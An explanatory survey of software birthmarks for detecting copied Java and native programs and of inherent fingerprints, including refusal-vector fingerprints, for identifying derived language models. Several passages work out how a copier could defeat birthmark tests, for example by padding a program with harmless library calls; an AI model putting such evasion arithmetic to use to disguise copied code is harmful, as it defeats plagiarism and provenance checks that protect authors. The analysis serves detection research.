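# Software birthmarks and refusal-vector fingerprints: what survives when a program or a language model is altered

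## How copied programs and derived language models are identified

A software birthmark is a trait of a program, found in its code or observed while it runs, that helps show that another program is a copy. It results from how the programmers built the program and isn't added on purpose. Researchers now look for similar traits in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One is the refusal-vector fingerprint, which is computed from the difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. It helps determine whether one model was built from another.

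People alter the programs and language models they copy, sometimes to hide the copying and sometimes to change what the copy does. How much can a copy be altered before its birthmark or fingerprint no longer identifies the original?

Both kinds of trait survive some changes, but the two fields have mostly tested different kinds of change. Studies of programs have concentrated on obfuscation, which rewrites a program's code to make it hard to read or recognise while keeping its behaviour the same. Studies of models have concentrated on fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. It deliberately changes the model's behaviour but usually leaves most of the structure of the model's numbers in place. A high survival rate in one field is therefore weak evidence about the other.

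### Static and dynamic birthmarks

The usual definition comes from a group in Nara, Japan, which first presented it at a conference in 2004. In the journal version, Tamada, Nakamura and colleagues (2005), in *Java Birthmarks*, let the user decide what counts as a copy: an exact duplicate, say, or a version in which someone has renamed every variable. Let f be a method for extracting characteristics from a program. Then f(p) is a birthmark of the program p if two conditions hold:

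1. The method obtains f(p) from p alone, without any extra information.
2. If q is a copy of p, then f(p) = f(q).

This is a static birthmark, because it is extracted from the code without running it. Myles and Collberg (2004), in *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks*, added the dynamic birthmark f(p, i), which is extracted by running program p on input i. If q is a copy of p, then f(p, i) = f(q, i). Their own dynamic birthmark records the route a run takes through the program's branches and loops.

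Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, use one of the simplest static birthmarks, the set of all runs of k consecutive instructions in the compiled program. With k = 2, the sequence aload_0, getfield, ifnull, return gives three pairs. If an obfuscator inserts a do-nothing instruction between getfield and ifnull, the program behaves exactly as before, but two new pairs replace one of the original three, so the two versions share only two of five distinct pairs. One insertion hardly matters in a long program, but an obfuscator can make insertions throughout it.

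Dynamic birthmarks try to avoid this problem by ignoring how the code looks. In *Design and Evaluation of Dynamic Software Birthmarks Based on API Calls*, Tamada, Okamoto and colleagues log the order and frequency of a program's calls to Windows functions, such as those that open files. A copier can hardly replace these calls without changing what the program does. *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java*, which introduced the API Birthmark, makes a related argument that attackers find run-time behaviour harder to analyse than code, and so harder to change without breaking the program. However, a dynamic birthmark reflects only the code that runs on the chosen input, and in the Windows study the input was to start each program and immediately quit.

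### Resilience and credibility

Myles and Collberg state that a good birthmark f should be resilient and credible. It is resilient to a set T of semantics-preserving transformations, which leave a program's observable behaviour the same, if f(p) = f(p′) for any program p′ obtained by applying T to p. It is credible if f(p) ≠ f(q) when two people independently write p and q for the same task.

The words "to T" matter. No birthmark is resilient in general, only to the transformations that somebody has tried or reasoned about.

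Requiring two birthmarks to be equal is also too strict in practice, because changing one element makes them unequal. Researchers therefore compute a similarity between 0 and 1 and set a threshold. In the k-gram study, Fedorov and colleagues choose a number ε between 0.5 and 1. A similarity above ε counts as copying, a similarity of 1 − ε or less counts as independence, and anything between is inconclusive. Resilience is then the share of true copies that the test classifies as copies, and credibility is the share of independent programs that it classifies as independent. They combine the two using the harmonic mean, which is low when either is low. For example, a test that labels every program a copy has perfect resilience but no credibility, so its combined score is zero.

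The set T has grown. Early work used automatic obfuscators and optimisers. In the k-gram study, researchers instructed three language models to change the syntax, formatting and structure of Java files while preserving their function. Depending on the model, 10 to 54 of the 352 files no longer compiled. The researchers dropped those files, but a file that compiles may still behave differently from the original.

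In *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) also count modified and extended code as reuse, because people who seriously reuse code rarely keep its functions unchanged. They approximate such reuse by comparing different versions of the same software across 35 Java projects. These programs are more like fine-tuned models, whose behaviour also changes. Comparing versions may make the test easier, however, since a team that updates its own program has no reason to disguise it.

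Research on obfuscation uses "resilience" to mean how well an obfuscation withstands a tool that tries to undo it, not how well a birthmark survives changes to a program. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) traces this usage to work from 1997. An obfuscation that is resilient in this sense makes it harder for a birthmark to survive.

### Why a match is a hint and not proof

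By definition, a program and its copy have the same birthmark, but programs that are not copies can also share one, so a match does not prove theft, as Tamada and colleagues state in *Java Birthmarks*. When they compared the class files within well-known Java packages with one another, some of the files they could not tell apart were tiny, with only one or two method calls, too little to be distinctive. Others contained nearly identical routines, apparently copied and pasted, so those matches were correct.

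Myles and Collberg tested birthmarks on two programs that compute factorials, one recursively and one iteratively. Neither program is a copy of the other, but the pair scored 100% similarity on three of the four static birthmarks from the Nara group and 50% on Myles and Collberg's dynamic birthmark. Toy programs are a hard case because larger programs have more details that can differ.

In theory, if two programs have different birthmarks, neither is a copy of the other. This no longer holds if an obfuscator can change the birthmark, so low similarity does not rule out copying. The formal definition also treats "is a copy of" as a symmetric relation, so even a perfect birthmark would not show which program was copied from the other.

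Unlike a birthmark, a watermark can name the program's owner, because the developer inserts it, for example as an identifier hidden in the code. But the developer has to insert it before release, so it can't help with software already in circulation, and an alteration may erase it. Myles and Collberg hid half of a watermark in the name of a new field and the other half in the name of a new method. An obfuscator that renamed every identifier destroyed the watermark, but their birthmark still showed 100% similarity between the original and obfuscated programs.

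### What people do to language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers, often billions, that training has adjusted, and anyone who has them can run the model. The weights form matrices in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and outputs an updated one. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the probabilities of the next token as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the last hidden state, W and b are weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one.

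Developers alter models in a handful of common ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, for instance questions with good answers. Any of the weights may move.
- A low-rank adapter is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. The original matrix stays as it is, and training adjusts only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices, which can change the original in just a few directions.
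- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.
- Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits of memory.
- Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network.
- Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", either by matching the teacher's probabilities or by learning from texts that the teacher wrote.

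A derived model is one whose weights started from another model's weights. A distilled student therefore does not derive from its teacher, though it may well derive from a third model if its makers did not train it from scratch.

Fine-tuning can leave the direction of a model's weights almost unchanged. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the weights of released models. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.99 or more for seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-following version, but between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialists in mathematics and programming, which had far more additional training. Two published versions of the open model OLMo 2 1B that appeared to be parent and child had a similarity of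 0.00 and did not share a starting point. Altaf instead took as the parent a checkpoint from a side branch of the same project, which matched the child at 0.995.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the structure within each matrix changes during fine-tuning. Any matrix W factors into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions called singular vectors and Σ holds their strengths. The strongest directions hardly turned during fine-tuning, while weaker directions and those in deeper layers turned more. Restoring the original directions in fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, barely changed performance, but substituting random directions clearly reduced it.

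Longer training erodes this structure, though some traits survive more training than others. *REEF* (2024), a study of fingerprints based on hidden states, found that a plain comparison of weights failed to identify a descendant of Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 1.8 billion tokens. Its own method, which compares hidden states, still identified a descendant after 700 billion tokens.

### Fingerprints of models

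Like a birthmark, an inherent fingerprint arises in a model unintentionally. Developers can also insert a fingerprint by training the model or editing its weights, typically so that it gives a fixed, odd answer to a secret prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, use "fingerprint" only for inherent traits and call inserted ones watermarks, while Xu, Yue and colleagues call both fingerprints.

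An examiner with white-box access has the model's weights and can read every hidden state, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses a refusal vector, which is the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in the hidden states, averaged over many layers. Extracting it requires white-box access, which an examiner usually lacks when the suspect model runs on someone else's servers.

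Credibility is as much a concern for models as for small Java files. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of seven models, none derived from another, on the same 200 prompts. They used centered kernel alignment, the same measure as *REEF*, but corrected it for a bias that inflates scores when there are few prompts. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although *REEF* treats only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so much of the similarity comes from training.

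In a further test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored closer to Qwen2.5-7b (0.685) than to its own instruction-following version (0.674). A fixed threshold would therefore have misclassified at least one of the two pairs. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 come from the same company, and shared training data may partly explain the result. Liu and colleagues describe conclusions from inherent fingerprints as generally probabilistic, and Tamada's group reached the same view of birthmarks twenty years earlier.

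### Alterations of programs and of models compared

Most alterations of a program have a rough counterpart among alterations of a model. Some of the pairs below are loose analogies. For example, recompiling a program should not change its behaviour, while quantising a model changes its answers slightly. The closest counterpart to obfuscation is a transformation that preserves the model's outputs, such as a rotation of its internal coordinates. Xu and Sheng did not test such a transformation.

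| Change to a program | Keeps behaviour? | Keeps code structure? | Nearest change to a model | Keeps behaviour? | Keeps weight structure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation, or a rewrite by a language model | Yes, barring errors | No | Output-preserving rotation or reordering | Yes | Individual weights change, relations between them stay |
| Recompiling with another compiler or other settings | Yes | Partly: instructions change, system calls mostly stay | Quantisation | Nearly | Yes, apart from rounding |
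| Removing unused code | Yes | Mostly | Pruning | Partly | Partly, depending on how much goes |
| New version with changed and added functions | No | Mostly | Fine-tuning | No, by design | Mostly, but much less after very long training |
| Adding a plug-in | No, it adds functions | Yes | Low-rank adapter | No, by design | Yes, with a small addition on top |
| Copying some modules into another project | Only for the copied modules | Only inside the copied modules | Merging | A blend of the parents | Partly, diluted by the other parents |
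| Writing a new program that imitates the old one | As far as the imitation succeeds | No | Distillation | Roughly | No, the student takes no weights from the teacher |

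## Tests of birthmarks on obfuscated Java programs

Early studies of birthmarks mostly used Java programs. A Java program consists of classes, which bundle data with the functions, or methods, that work on it. A compiler turns each class into a separate file of simple instructions. These class files keep so much of the original structure that decompilers can recover readable source code from them. Developers who want to prevent this run an obfuscator on their programs before release. A copier can use the same obfuscator to hide a theft, so researchers use existing obfuscators as attacks when they test birthmarks.

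### Four static birthmarks

Tamada and colleagues extract four static birthmarks from each class file:

- Constant values: the type and initial value of each variable that the class declares.
- Method calls: the calls to library methods, in the order in which they appear in the file.
- Inheritance: the chain of classes on which the class builds, with the programmer's own classes blanked out.
- Used classes: an alphabetical list of the library classes that the class mentions.

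Apart from the constant values, these birthmarks consist of names from well-known libraries. A copier can easily rename the program's own classes and methods, but must call a library method by the name the library gives it.

The researchers tested the birthmarks by altering Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs, with three obfuscators and an optimiser, then comparing 376 class files with their altered versions. Across all four birthmarks, the average similarity ranged from 89% to 99% depending on the tool, and the lowest score for any class file was 27%. The obfuscator CodeShield had the lowest average. It rewrote ordinary if-statements as error handling, which added new library classes to the list of used classes. The list became much more stable when the researchers excluded all error classes. But they chose this fix after seeing what CodeShield does, and another obfuscator could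 add other kinds of classes.

The choice of compiler also affects birthmarks. When the researchers compiled another program's source code with three compilers, the resulting class files were 88% to 93% similar on average. One compiler sometimes changed the order of the methods, which reordered the list of method calls.

### The path through a program

Myles and Collberg suspected that simple transformations could defeat these static birthmarks, so they looked for a trait in the running program instead. They compute their whole-program-path birthmark in five steps:

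1. Divide the program into blocks of instructions that always run in one go, and number every possible step from one block to another.
2. Run the program and record the numbers of the steps it takes.
3. Compress this record with an algorithm that replaces each repeated stretch with a rule.
4. Draw the rules as a graph, with an arrow from each rule to everything it contains.
5. Delete the step numbers from the graph, so that only the rules and the arrows between them remain.

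A loop that runs four times, twice through each of two branches, might leave the record 1 2347 2347 2567 2567 8. Compressing the record gives the rules R1 = 2 3 4 7 and R2 = 2 5 6 7, and a top rule R0 = 1 R1 R1 R2 R2 8. The birthmark leaves out the step numbers and keeps only the two arrows from R0 to R1 and the two from R0 to R2, so it captures only how the program repeats itself. If an obfuscator adds a pointless step to the first branch, R1 gets longer but the birthmark stays the same.

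Myles and Collberg compare two programs by finding the largest piece the programs' graphs share and dividing its size by that of the original program's graph. They tested the method on wc.jar, a small Java version of the Unix word counter wc. They altered it with each of the 31 obfuscations in SandMark, an academic toolkit, then with several of these in succession, and with three other obfuscators. Every altered version scored 100%.

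The static birthmarks did much worse on the same program. One SandMark obfuscation reduced the similarity of the constant values to 0%, and another reduced the similarity of the method calls to 5%. Four obfuscations together reduced the method-call similarity to 1%, and a different set of four reduced the similarity of the used classes to 52%.

A later test explains much of the gap between these scores and the averages of 89% and more from Tamada's group. In *k-gram Based Software Birthmarks*, Myles and Collberg (2005) retested the static birthmarks on Conzilla, a program with 524 classes. The table gives the percentage similarity between the original and obfuscated versions of each program, for two obfuscators that they used on both. The last row is a birthmark from the 2005 paper.

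| Birthmark | wc.jar, Smokescreen | wc.jar, CodeShield | Conzilla, Smokescreen | Conzilla, CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant values | 83 | 83 | 1 | 1 |
| Method calls | 16 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Inheritance | 100 | 100 | 25 | 23 |
| Used classes | 100 | 45 | 100 | 40 |
| Whole program path | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Instruction sequences (k = 5) | – | – | 74 | 100 |

Tamada's group compared each original class file with the altered file they knew came from it. Myles and Collberg tested the whole program without knowing which classes corresponded. Constant values, method calls and inheritance are all ordered lists, so an obfuscator that rearranges the code changes the positions of the items. An examiner could compare every original class with every altered one, but this would take about 275,000 comparisons for Conzilla, and tiny classes would match by chance. The high averages therefore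 hold only where the examiner already knows which parts to compare, and an obfuscator can remove that knowledge by renaming every class.

Myles and Collberg called their evaluation of the path birthmark preliminary and named two kinds of transformation that damage it. Loop unrolling writes out the body of a loop several times, so one pass through the new loop does the work of several passes through the old one. Each copy of the body has its own step numbers, so some of the repetition disappears from the record. Inlining replaces a call to a method with a copy of the method's instructions. If a program calls a helper method from ten places, the same steps recur ten times and form a rule. After inlining, the ten copies have different step numbers and no longer form a rule.

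### Calls to library objects

In *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java*, David Schuler, Valentin Dallmeier and Christian Lindig adopted the idea of observing how a program interacts with its environment. Their API Birthmark reflects how a program uses objects from Java's standard library, such as a Vector (a list that can grow) or a Stack (a collection from which the program takes the newest item first). An API, or application programming interface, is the set of methods a library offers to programs.

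The researchers modify the program and the library to record the calls that each library object receives from the program during a run. The birthmark is the set of distinct sequences of k consecutive calls in these records. The similarity of two birthmarks A and B is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either. A similarity of at least 0.8 counts as copying and one of at most 0.2 as independence.

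For example, suppose k = 2 and a program uses one Vector and one Stack. It calls add, get, size on the Vector and pop, empty, peek, peek on the Stack. This gives five pairs: add–get, get–size, pop–empty, empty–peek and peek–peek. If a copy has the same five pairs and one new pair, the similarity is 5/6 = 0.83, and the test still classifies it as a copy. With two new pairs, the similarity is 5/7 = 0.71, and the result is inconclusive.

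The researchers tested the birthmark on six programs that read PNG images and six that parse XML, a format for structured text. They expected programs with the same task to be the hardest to tell apart. The programs had between 7 and 916 classes. The researchers developed the method on the PNG readers and checked it on the XML parsers, with k = 5 for both groups. They ran 11 versions of each program on the same input: the original, eight versions with one SandMark obfuscation each, one with all the obfuscations applied in succession, and one obfuscated by Zelix KlassMaster, a commercial tool reputed to be the strongest of its time. SandMark offered 33 obfuscations, but only eight were stable enough to handle all twelve programs.

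For ten of the twelve programs, every obfuscated version had the same birthmark as the original. For the other two, Imagero and JAI, the scores that Saarland University lists on the project's web page are all 0.99 or 1.00. Obfuscation probably didn't cause the scores of 0.99, since two runs of the unaltered programs also scored 0.99. Both programs use several threads (tasks that run side by side), and the order in which threads call a shared object can change from run to run. *Detecting Software Theft with API Call Sequence Sets*, an earlier paper on the method, attributes the difference in JAI to background threads of its graphical interface.

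Independent programs scored far lower. The highest similarity between two different PNG readers was 0.26, and every other pair was below 0.1. Among the XML parsers, the highest was 0.24, partly because all the parsers deliver their results to the same library object in a similar order. When the researchers ignored those calls, that pair's score fell to 0.00.

They also compared their API Birthmark directly with the path birthmark, but only on Sixlegs, a PNG reader with 39 classes, because the available software for path birthmarks couldn't handle larger programs. After Zelix KlassMaster obfuscated Sixlegs, the path birthmark gave a similarity of 0.08 and the API Birthmark gave 1.0.

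Myles and Collberg had used the same obfuscator on wc.jar and measured 100%. A word counter spends most of its time in one simple loop, so it probably gave the obfuscator few helper methods and little else to rearrange. The loop changes and inlining that Myles and Collberg had warned about may explain the collapse on Sixlegs, though the Saarland researchers didn't report which transformation caused it. The test on a single word counter missed this weakness, and the result from one image reader doesn't show how common it is.

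### What evasion would cost

A copier who knows about the API Birthmark could add calls to lower the similarity. The Saarland researchers argue that this would take substantial extra code, memory and running time, because at least 20% of all sequences would have to be new. That percentage is correct, since if the original has n sequences and the copier adds m new ones, the similarity is n/(n + m), which drops below 0.8 once m is more than a quarter of n. In the example with five pairs, that takes two new ones. To reach 0.2, where the programs would be classified as independent, the copier must add four times as many sequences as the original has, or 20 new pairs in the example.

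The copier needs to add far fewer calls than these numbers suggest, because the birthmark is a set. It counts each sequence once, however often it occurs, so the copier needs to run each new sequence only once. Suppose a program has 10,000 distinct sequences of five calls. Nine harmless methods of a Vector can form 9⁵ = 59,049 different sequences of five, and a single chain of 59,053 calls can contain them all. A short loop could make these calls on an otherwise unused Vector when the program starts. The similarity would drop to about 10,000/69,049 = 0.14, and the user would hardly notice the delay.

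Examiners can respond by changing the measure. The Saarland researchers suggest considering how often the program makes each call, which would force the copier to repeat the new calls many times. An examiner could also compute |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of the original's sequences that reappear in the suspect program. Added sequences can't lower this share, which stays at 5/5 in the example.

The copier would then have to disrupt the existing sequences. If the copy calls the Stack's size method between pop and empty, two new pairs replace the pair pop–empty. This single call reduces the similarity to 4/7 = 0.57 and the share of surviving pairs to 4/5. With k = 5, one inserted call can break up to four sequences and create up to five. The inserted calls must have no side effects, so an examiner with a list of all methods without side effects could leave them out of the birthmark. In 2007, however,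 no automatic analysis could produce that list for large programs.

A copier could also insert calls that cancel each other out, or bundle a private copy of the library with the program and obfuscate both. The Saarland researchers expect such cancelling calls to be hard to find automatically. They note that bundling the library makes the program bigger, cuts it off from Java updates and may stop it from running on other Java systems.

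The obfuscators in the study rename, split and merge the program's own code but leave its library calls unchanged. The scores of 1.0 are therefore good evidence that the birthmark survives ordinary obfuscation, but weak evidence that it would survive a copier who deliberately tries to remove it.

### Different inputs, more threads and stolen libraries

The Saarland researchers tested how much their birthmark depends on the input by splitting their roughly 100 test images into two halves and comparing runs on different halves. Runs of the same program matched less well than on identical input, but better than runs of unrelated programs.

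Threads can lower similarity more than the scores of 0.99 suggest. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Reviving Sequential Program Birthmarking for Multithreaded Software Plagiarism Detection*, retested the API Birthmark on four multithreaded Java programs and 149 obfuscated versions of them. The average similarity was 0.963, but the lowest was 0.470, well within the inconclusive range. These scores reflect both threads and obfuscation. When the researchers also separated the calls by thread, the lowest score rose to as much as 0.618, so threads probably account for part of the loss.

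The API Birthmark handles threads better than most dynamic birthmarks because it keeps a separate record for each object. A birthmark based on the overall order of system calls (requests to the operating system) gave a similarity score of only 0.27 between runs of the same small, unaltered program with eight threads.

In the same study, 40 of 156 attempts to apply a single SandMark obfuscation failed because the obfuscation didn't suit the program, the result didn't compile or its output was wrong. A copier therefore can't simply apply every transformation, and has to check that the program still works.

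People also steal parts of programs. The Saarland researchers took four applications that each use one of the six PNG readers as a library, and computed the share of each reader's sequences that also occurred when the application ran. The share was above 67% for the reader that the application used and 36% or less for the others, so the right library ranked first in all four cases, even though the rest of each application added its own calls. But a share of 67% would fall short of the 0.8 required for whole programs, so an examiner looking for a stolen library needs a lower threshold or a ranking of candidates. The researchers called this a limited experiment, and they didn't obfuscate the applications.

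### Sequences of instructions

Myles and Collberg proposed the k-gram birthmark in the paper with the Conzilla test. They collect the instruction sequences within each method and then pool them, so the order of methods and classes doesn't matter. They also ignore how often a sequence occurs, because some obfuscators duplicate blocks of code. They measure similarity as the share of the original's sequences that reappear in the suspect program, so a copier can't lower it by adding code.

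Moss, a widely used tool for finding plagiarism among students, compares source code. Collberg's group had found that compiling a Java program and then decompiling it was enough to reduce the similarity measured by Moss to 0%, which was a good reason to work with compiled instructions instead.

To test credibility, Myles and Collberg took 222 Java programs from the internet and compared them in 111 pairs. With k = 5, the similarity was 40% or less for 106 pairs. Of the other five, one pair consisted of identical programs and four consisted of two versions of the same program, so none was a false alarm. This test is easier than telling six PNG readers apart, because randomly paired programs usually do different jobs.

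The birthmark's resilience varied with the obfuscator. On Conzilla, CodeShield had no effect on the birthmark for any k from 2 to 8. With Smokescreen, the similarity fell from 93% to 62% as k grew, because a longer sequence is more likely to contain a change. Of 33 SandMark obfuscations, 25 left a similarity of at least 80%. The hardest combination of four left 65% with k = 5, while the four static birthmarks from Tamada's group, taken together, retained 1%. Myles and Collberg recommended k = 4 or 5, since shorter sequences occur in too many unrelated programs and obfuscation alters longer ones too easily.

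In *Dynamic K-Gram Based Software Birthmark*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2008) turned the static k-gram birthmark into a dynamic one. They run the program on a given input and use a slicing tool to pick out the instructions that contributed to a result. In their tests with academic obfuscators, the dynamic version was more resilient than the static one. This makes sense for obfuscations that insert dead code, because a birthmark taken from a run can't include instructions that never ran.

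### Code rewritten by language models

An obfuscator applies a fixed list of transformations, but a language model can restructure code much as a programmer would. In their survey of detection methods, *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism*, Folea and Slusanschi (2026) report that language models have already altered source code so well that the copying went undetected.

In the k-gram study, Fedorov and colleagues tested whether such copies can still be detected from the compiled code. They collected 19,277 Java files from popular open-source projects. Only 1,812 of these compiled on their own, and 352 had a suitable length, between about 30 and 1,000 lines of actual code. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 each rewrote all 352. The researchers compared the originals with their rewritten versions and with an equal number of unrelated files from other projects,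 using every k from 1 to 6 and six measures of similarity.

Sequences of two or three instructions worked best, with average combined scores for resilience and credibility of 0.830 (k = 2) and 0.822 (k = 3). Scores declined for longer sequences. Single instructions did worst because unrelated programs use largely the same ones. The best k is lower than the 4 or 5 that Myles and Collberg had recommended against obfuscators, probably because a language model rearranges code more thoroughly and leaves fewer long sequences intact.

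The choice of measure mattered even more. With k = 1 excluded, the Dice index, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), had the highest average score, 0.946. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, averaged 0.276. The researchers suggest that rewriting changes the order of the instructions, which affects edit distance but not the overlap between sets.

Their decision rule may also contribute, because its threshold for a copy is always above 0.5. In the earlier example of one inserted instruction, the two versions share two of five distinct pairs. Their overlap, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, is 0.4, too low to count as a copy under this rule, while their Dice index is 4/7 ≈ 0.57, which can be high enough. The Dice index equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the overlap, so the two measures always rank pairs of programs in the same order, and any advantage of the Dice index comes from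 the threshold. Edit distance may have the same problem if true copies mostly score below 0.5.

Files from ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to recognise. Excluding edit distance and k = 1, their average score was 0.86, compared with 0.93 for each of the other two models. Although its obfuscation was the strongest, ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced the fewest files that failed to compile.

These results are encouraging for birthmarks but probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the best threshold for each setting using the same files they scored, so the scores would likely be lower on new files. The unrelated files came from arbitrary other projects and seldom did the same job as the original. The models were also small, rewrote each file only once, and were told to make the code look different, not to defeat a k-gram test. Folea and Slusanschi mention Mossad, a program that generates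 code variants solely to defeat plagiarism detectors. A language model that could run the birthmark test itself and retry until its code passed would be much harder to catch.

### Comparing whole projects

A company that copies code often takes a few parts of a large project and builds something new around them. Fedorov and colleagues address this in their project-wise comparison. The basic method matches each class file in either project with the most similar file in the other, then averages the similarity scores. If someone has copied only a few files, they are hard to detect in an average that includes hundreds of unrelated ones.

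Small files cause the opposite problem, because they can match by chance. Folea and Slusanschi recall an extreme case from the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who found that he and his longtime colleague Dennis Ritchie had written the same 20-line program, character for character.

Fedorov and colleagues therefore give larger files more weight and average only the highest 1% of the weighted matches. A file with K distinct instruction sequences gets a weight of ln K divided by the largest ln K in the two projects. If the largest file has 1,000 sequences, a file with 20 has a weight of 3.0/6.9 = 0.43, so a perfect match between two 20-sequence files counts as only 0.43.

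Their test used four versions each of 35 Java projects from ten categories. Pairs of versions of the same project stood in for copies, and pairs of different projects from the same category counted as independent. They first removed outside libraries and very small files, which left 34,855 of 198,906 class files.

The combined score averaged 0.950, compared with 0.815 for an older method and 0.897 for the plain average of all the best matches in both directions. Both changes, keeping only the top 1% of matches and adding weights, were necessary. Without the weights, the median score was worse than random guessing because chance matches between small files filled the top of the list.

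Edit distance was the best measure here, though it was by far the worst on code rewritten by language models. Nobody had disguised these projects, so the order of the instructions was more likely to survive. The researchers could also place the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, so measures that give low scores were not at a disadvantage. The two studies don't show which of these differences matters more.

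The test shows that a static birthmark can survive years of ordinary development, including changes to what the program does. But as in the study of rewritten code, the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data, this time separately for each category. They also didn't obfuscate any of the projects, and the Saarland researchers searched only for undisguised libraries, so neither test covers a copier who takes part of a program and then obfuscates it.

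## Tests of birthmarks on recompiled and obfuscated native programs

A native program, such as a Windows .exe file, consists of instructions for a particular type of processor. It usually keeps much less of its source code's structure than a Java class file does, and two compilers can turn the same source code into very different files. In *Software Plagiarism Detection with Birthmarks based on Dynamic Key Instruction Sequences*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues compiled the compression program bzip2 in 12 ways, using two compilers and several settings. The files ranged from 76 to 204 kilobytes and contained between 12,440 and 22,968 instructions.

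Much of this variation comes from choices that don't affect the result. The compiler decides:

- which registers, the processor's own small storage slots, hold which values;
- which instructions to use, since doubling a number can be a multiplication, an addition or a shift of its bits;
- whether to inline short functions and unroll loops;
- where in the file each piece of code goes.

A compiler has to preserve a program's results and its requests to the operating system, including the order of those requests where it matters. If a program writes a header and then the data, every compiled version must do the same. Most birthmarks for native programs therefore depend on what a program requests or computes during a run.

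### Calls to Windows functions

Tamada and colleagues extract two birthmarks from a program's calls to Windows functions. EXESEQ lists the calls in order, and EXEFREQ counts the calls to each function. To record the calls, they load a logging tool into the running program and change the table where the program looks up the addresses of Windows functions. Each call then goes through the tool, which logs it and passes it on to Windows.

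If two programs make m and n calls, and the longest unbroken run of calls they share has length k, their EXESEQ similarity is 2k/(m + n). Their EXEFREQ similarity is the cosine similarity of their lists of call counts.

The researchers compared five programs for editing the song information in MP3 files. One was an extended version of another, Super Tag Editor, and served as the copy. These two programs made 13,286 and 13,447 calls and shared a run of 12,781, so their similarity was 0.96 on EXESEQ and 0.9997 on EXEFREQ. The three independent editors scored at most 0.01 on EXESEQ and 0.39 on EXEFREQ against Super Tag Editor. A score of 0.39 is low but would be inconclusive at the common threshold of ε = 0.25, where 0.25 or less indicates independence and 0.75 or more indicates copying.

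They then recompiled Super Tag Editor with an Intel compiler and two versions of Microsoft's, each with debug settings (for finding errors) and release settings (for speed). The largest file was four times the size of the smallest, but every pair scored at least 0.92 on EXESEQ and 0.99 on EXEFREQ. The settings sometimes mattered more than the compiler. The release versions from Intel and the newer Microsoft compiler scored 0.9996 against each other on EXESEQ, while Intel's debug and release versions scored 0.95. These scores exclude four functions whose calls varied even between runs of the same file.

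This test used ordinary recompilation, without any obfuscator. Tamada, Okamoto and colleagues argue in an earlier paper, *Dynamic Software Birthmarks to Detect the Theft of Windows Applications*, that obfuscators can't replace calls to external libraries. They concede that a person could replace some of these calls by hand, but argue that others, such as the call that creates a window, can't be replaced because a program has no other way to create one.

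The argument is reasonable for replacing calls, but adding calls is much easier. EXESEQ as defined requires an unbroken match, so adding one harmless call halfway through the run would reduce the similarity to about 0.5, and adding four evenly spaced calls would reduce it to about 0.2. A measure that allows gaps would prevent this drop.

EXEFREQ is harder to change by adding a few calls, but adding many still works. Let L be the Euclidean length of the original program's vector of call counts. If a copier adds m calls to a function that the program didn't otherwise use, the cosine similarity between the original and the copy becomes L/√(L² + m²), which falls to 0.25 when m = √15 · L ≈ 3.9L. For Super Tag Editor, L is at most 13,286, so about 51,000 extra calls would be enough. A program can make that many calls to a simple function in well under a second.

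### System calls and programs that make few of them

Jhi, Jia and colleagues point out in *Program Characterization Using Runtime Values and Its Application to Software Plagiarism Detection* that a copier can reduce the visible calls by bundling private versions of some functions, as with Java libraries. System calls are harder to avoid because ordinary programs need them to reach files, the network and other resources that the operating system controls. The simplest system-call birthmark consists of all short sequences of consecutive calls in a run. A copier can break up these sequences by inserting harmless calls.

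Wang and colleagues (2009) addressed this problem with a graph of the dependences between system calls. For example, the call that opens a file returns a number that the call that reads the file needs, so an arrow connects the two. An unrelated call between them doesn't affect the arrow. Jhi and colleagues note that a copier can still insert a harmless call into the dependence, such as one that duplicates the file number before the program uses it. Comparing graphs is also slow, and Tian and colleagues consider it impractical for graphs with several thousand calls.

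System-call birthmarks don't suit programs that mostly compute. A checksum program opens a file, reads it and prints a line of text. Many unrelated programs do the same, so the birthmark can't distinguish the checksum program from them, even if alterations leave it unchanged. System calls also differ between operating systems, so these birthmarks can't detect a Linux program that someone has recompiled for Windows.

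### The values that a program computes

Jhi and colleagues record the numbers that a program computes from its input. Suppose a program reads the number 5 and calculates its factorial in a loop. It computes 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120, whichever registers the compiler chooses. The method has five steps:

1. Run the original program in an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor. Mark the input, and mark every value that the program derives from it. This is known as taint analysis.
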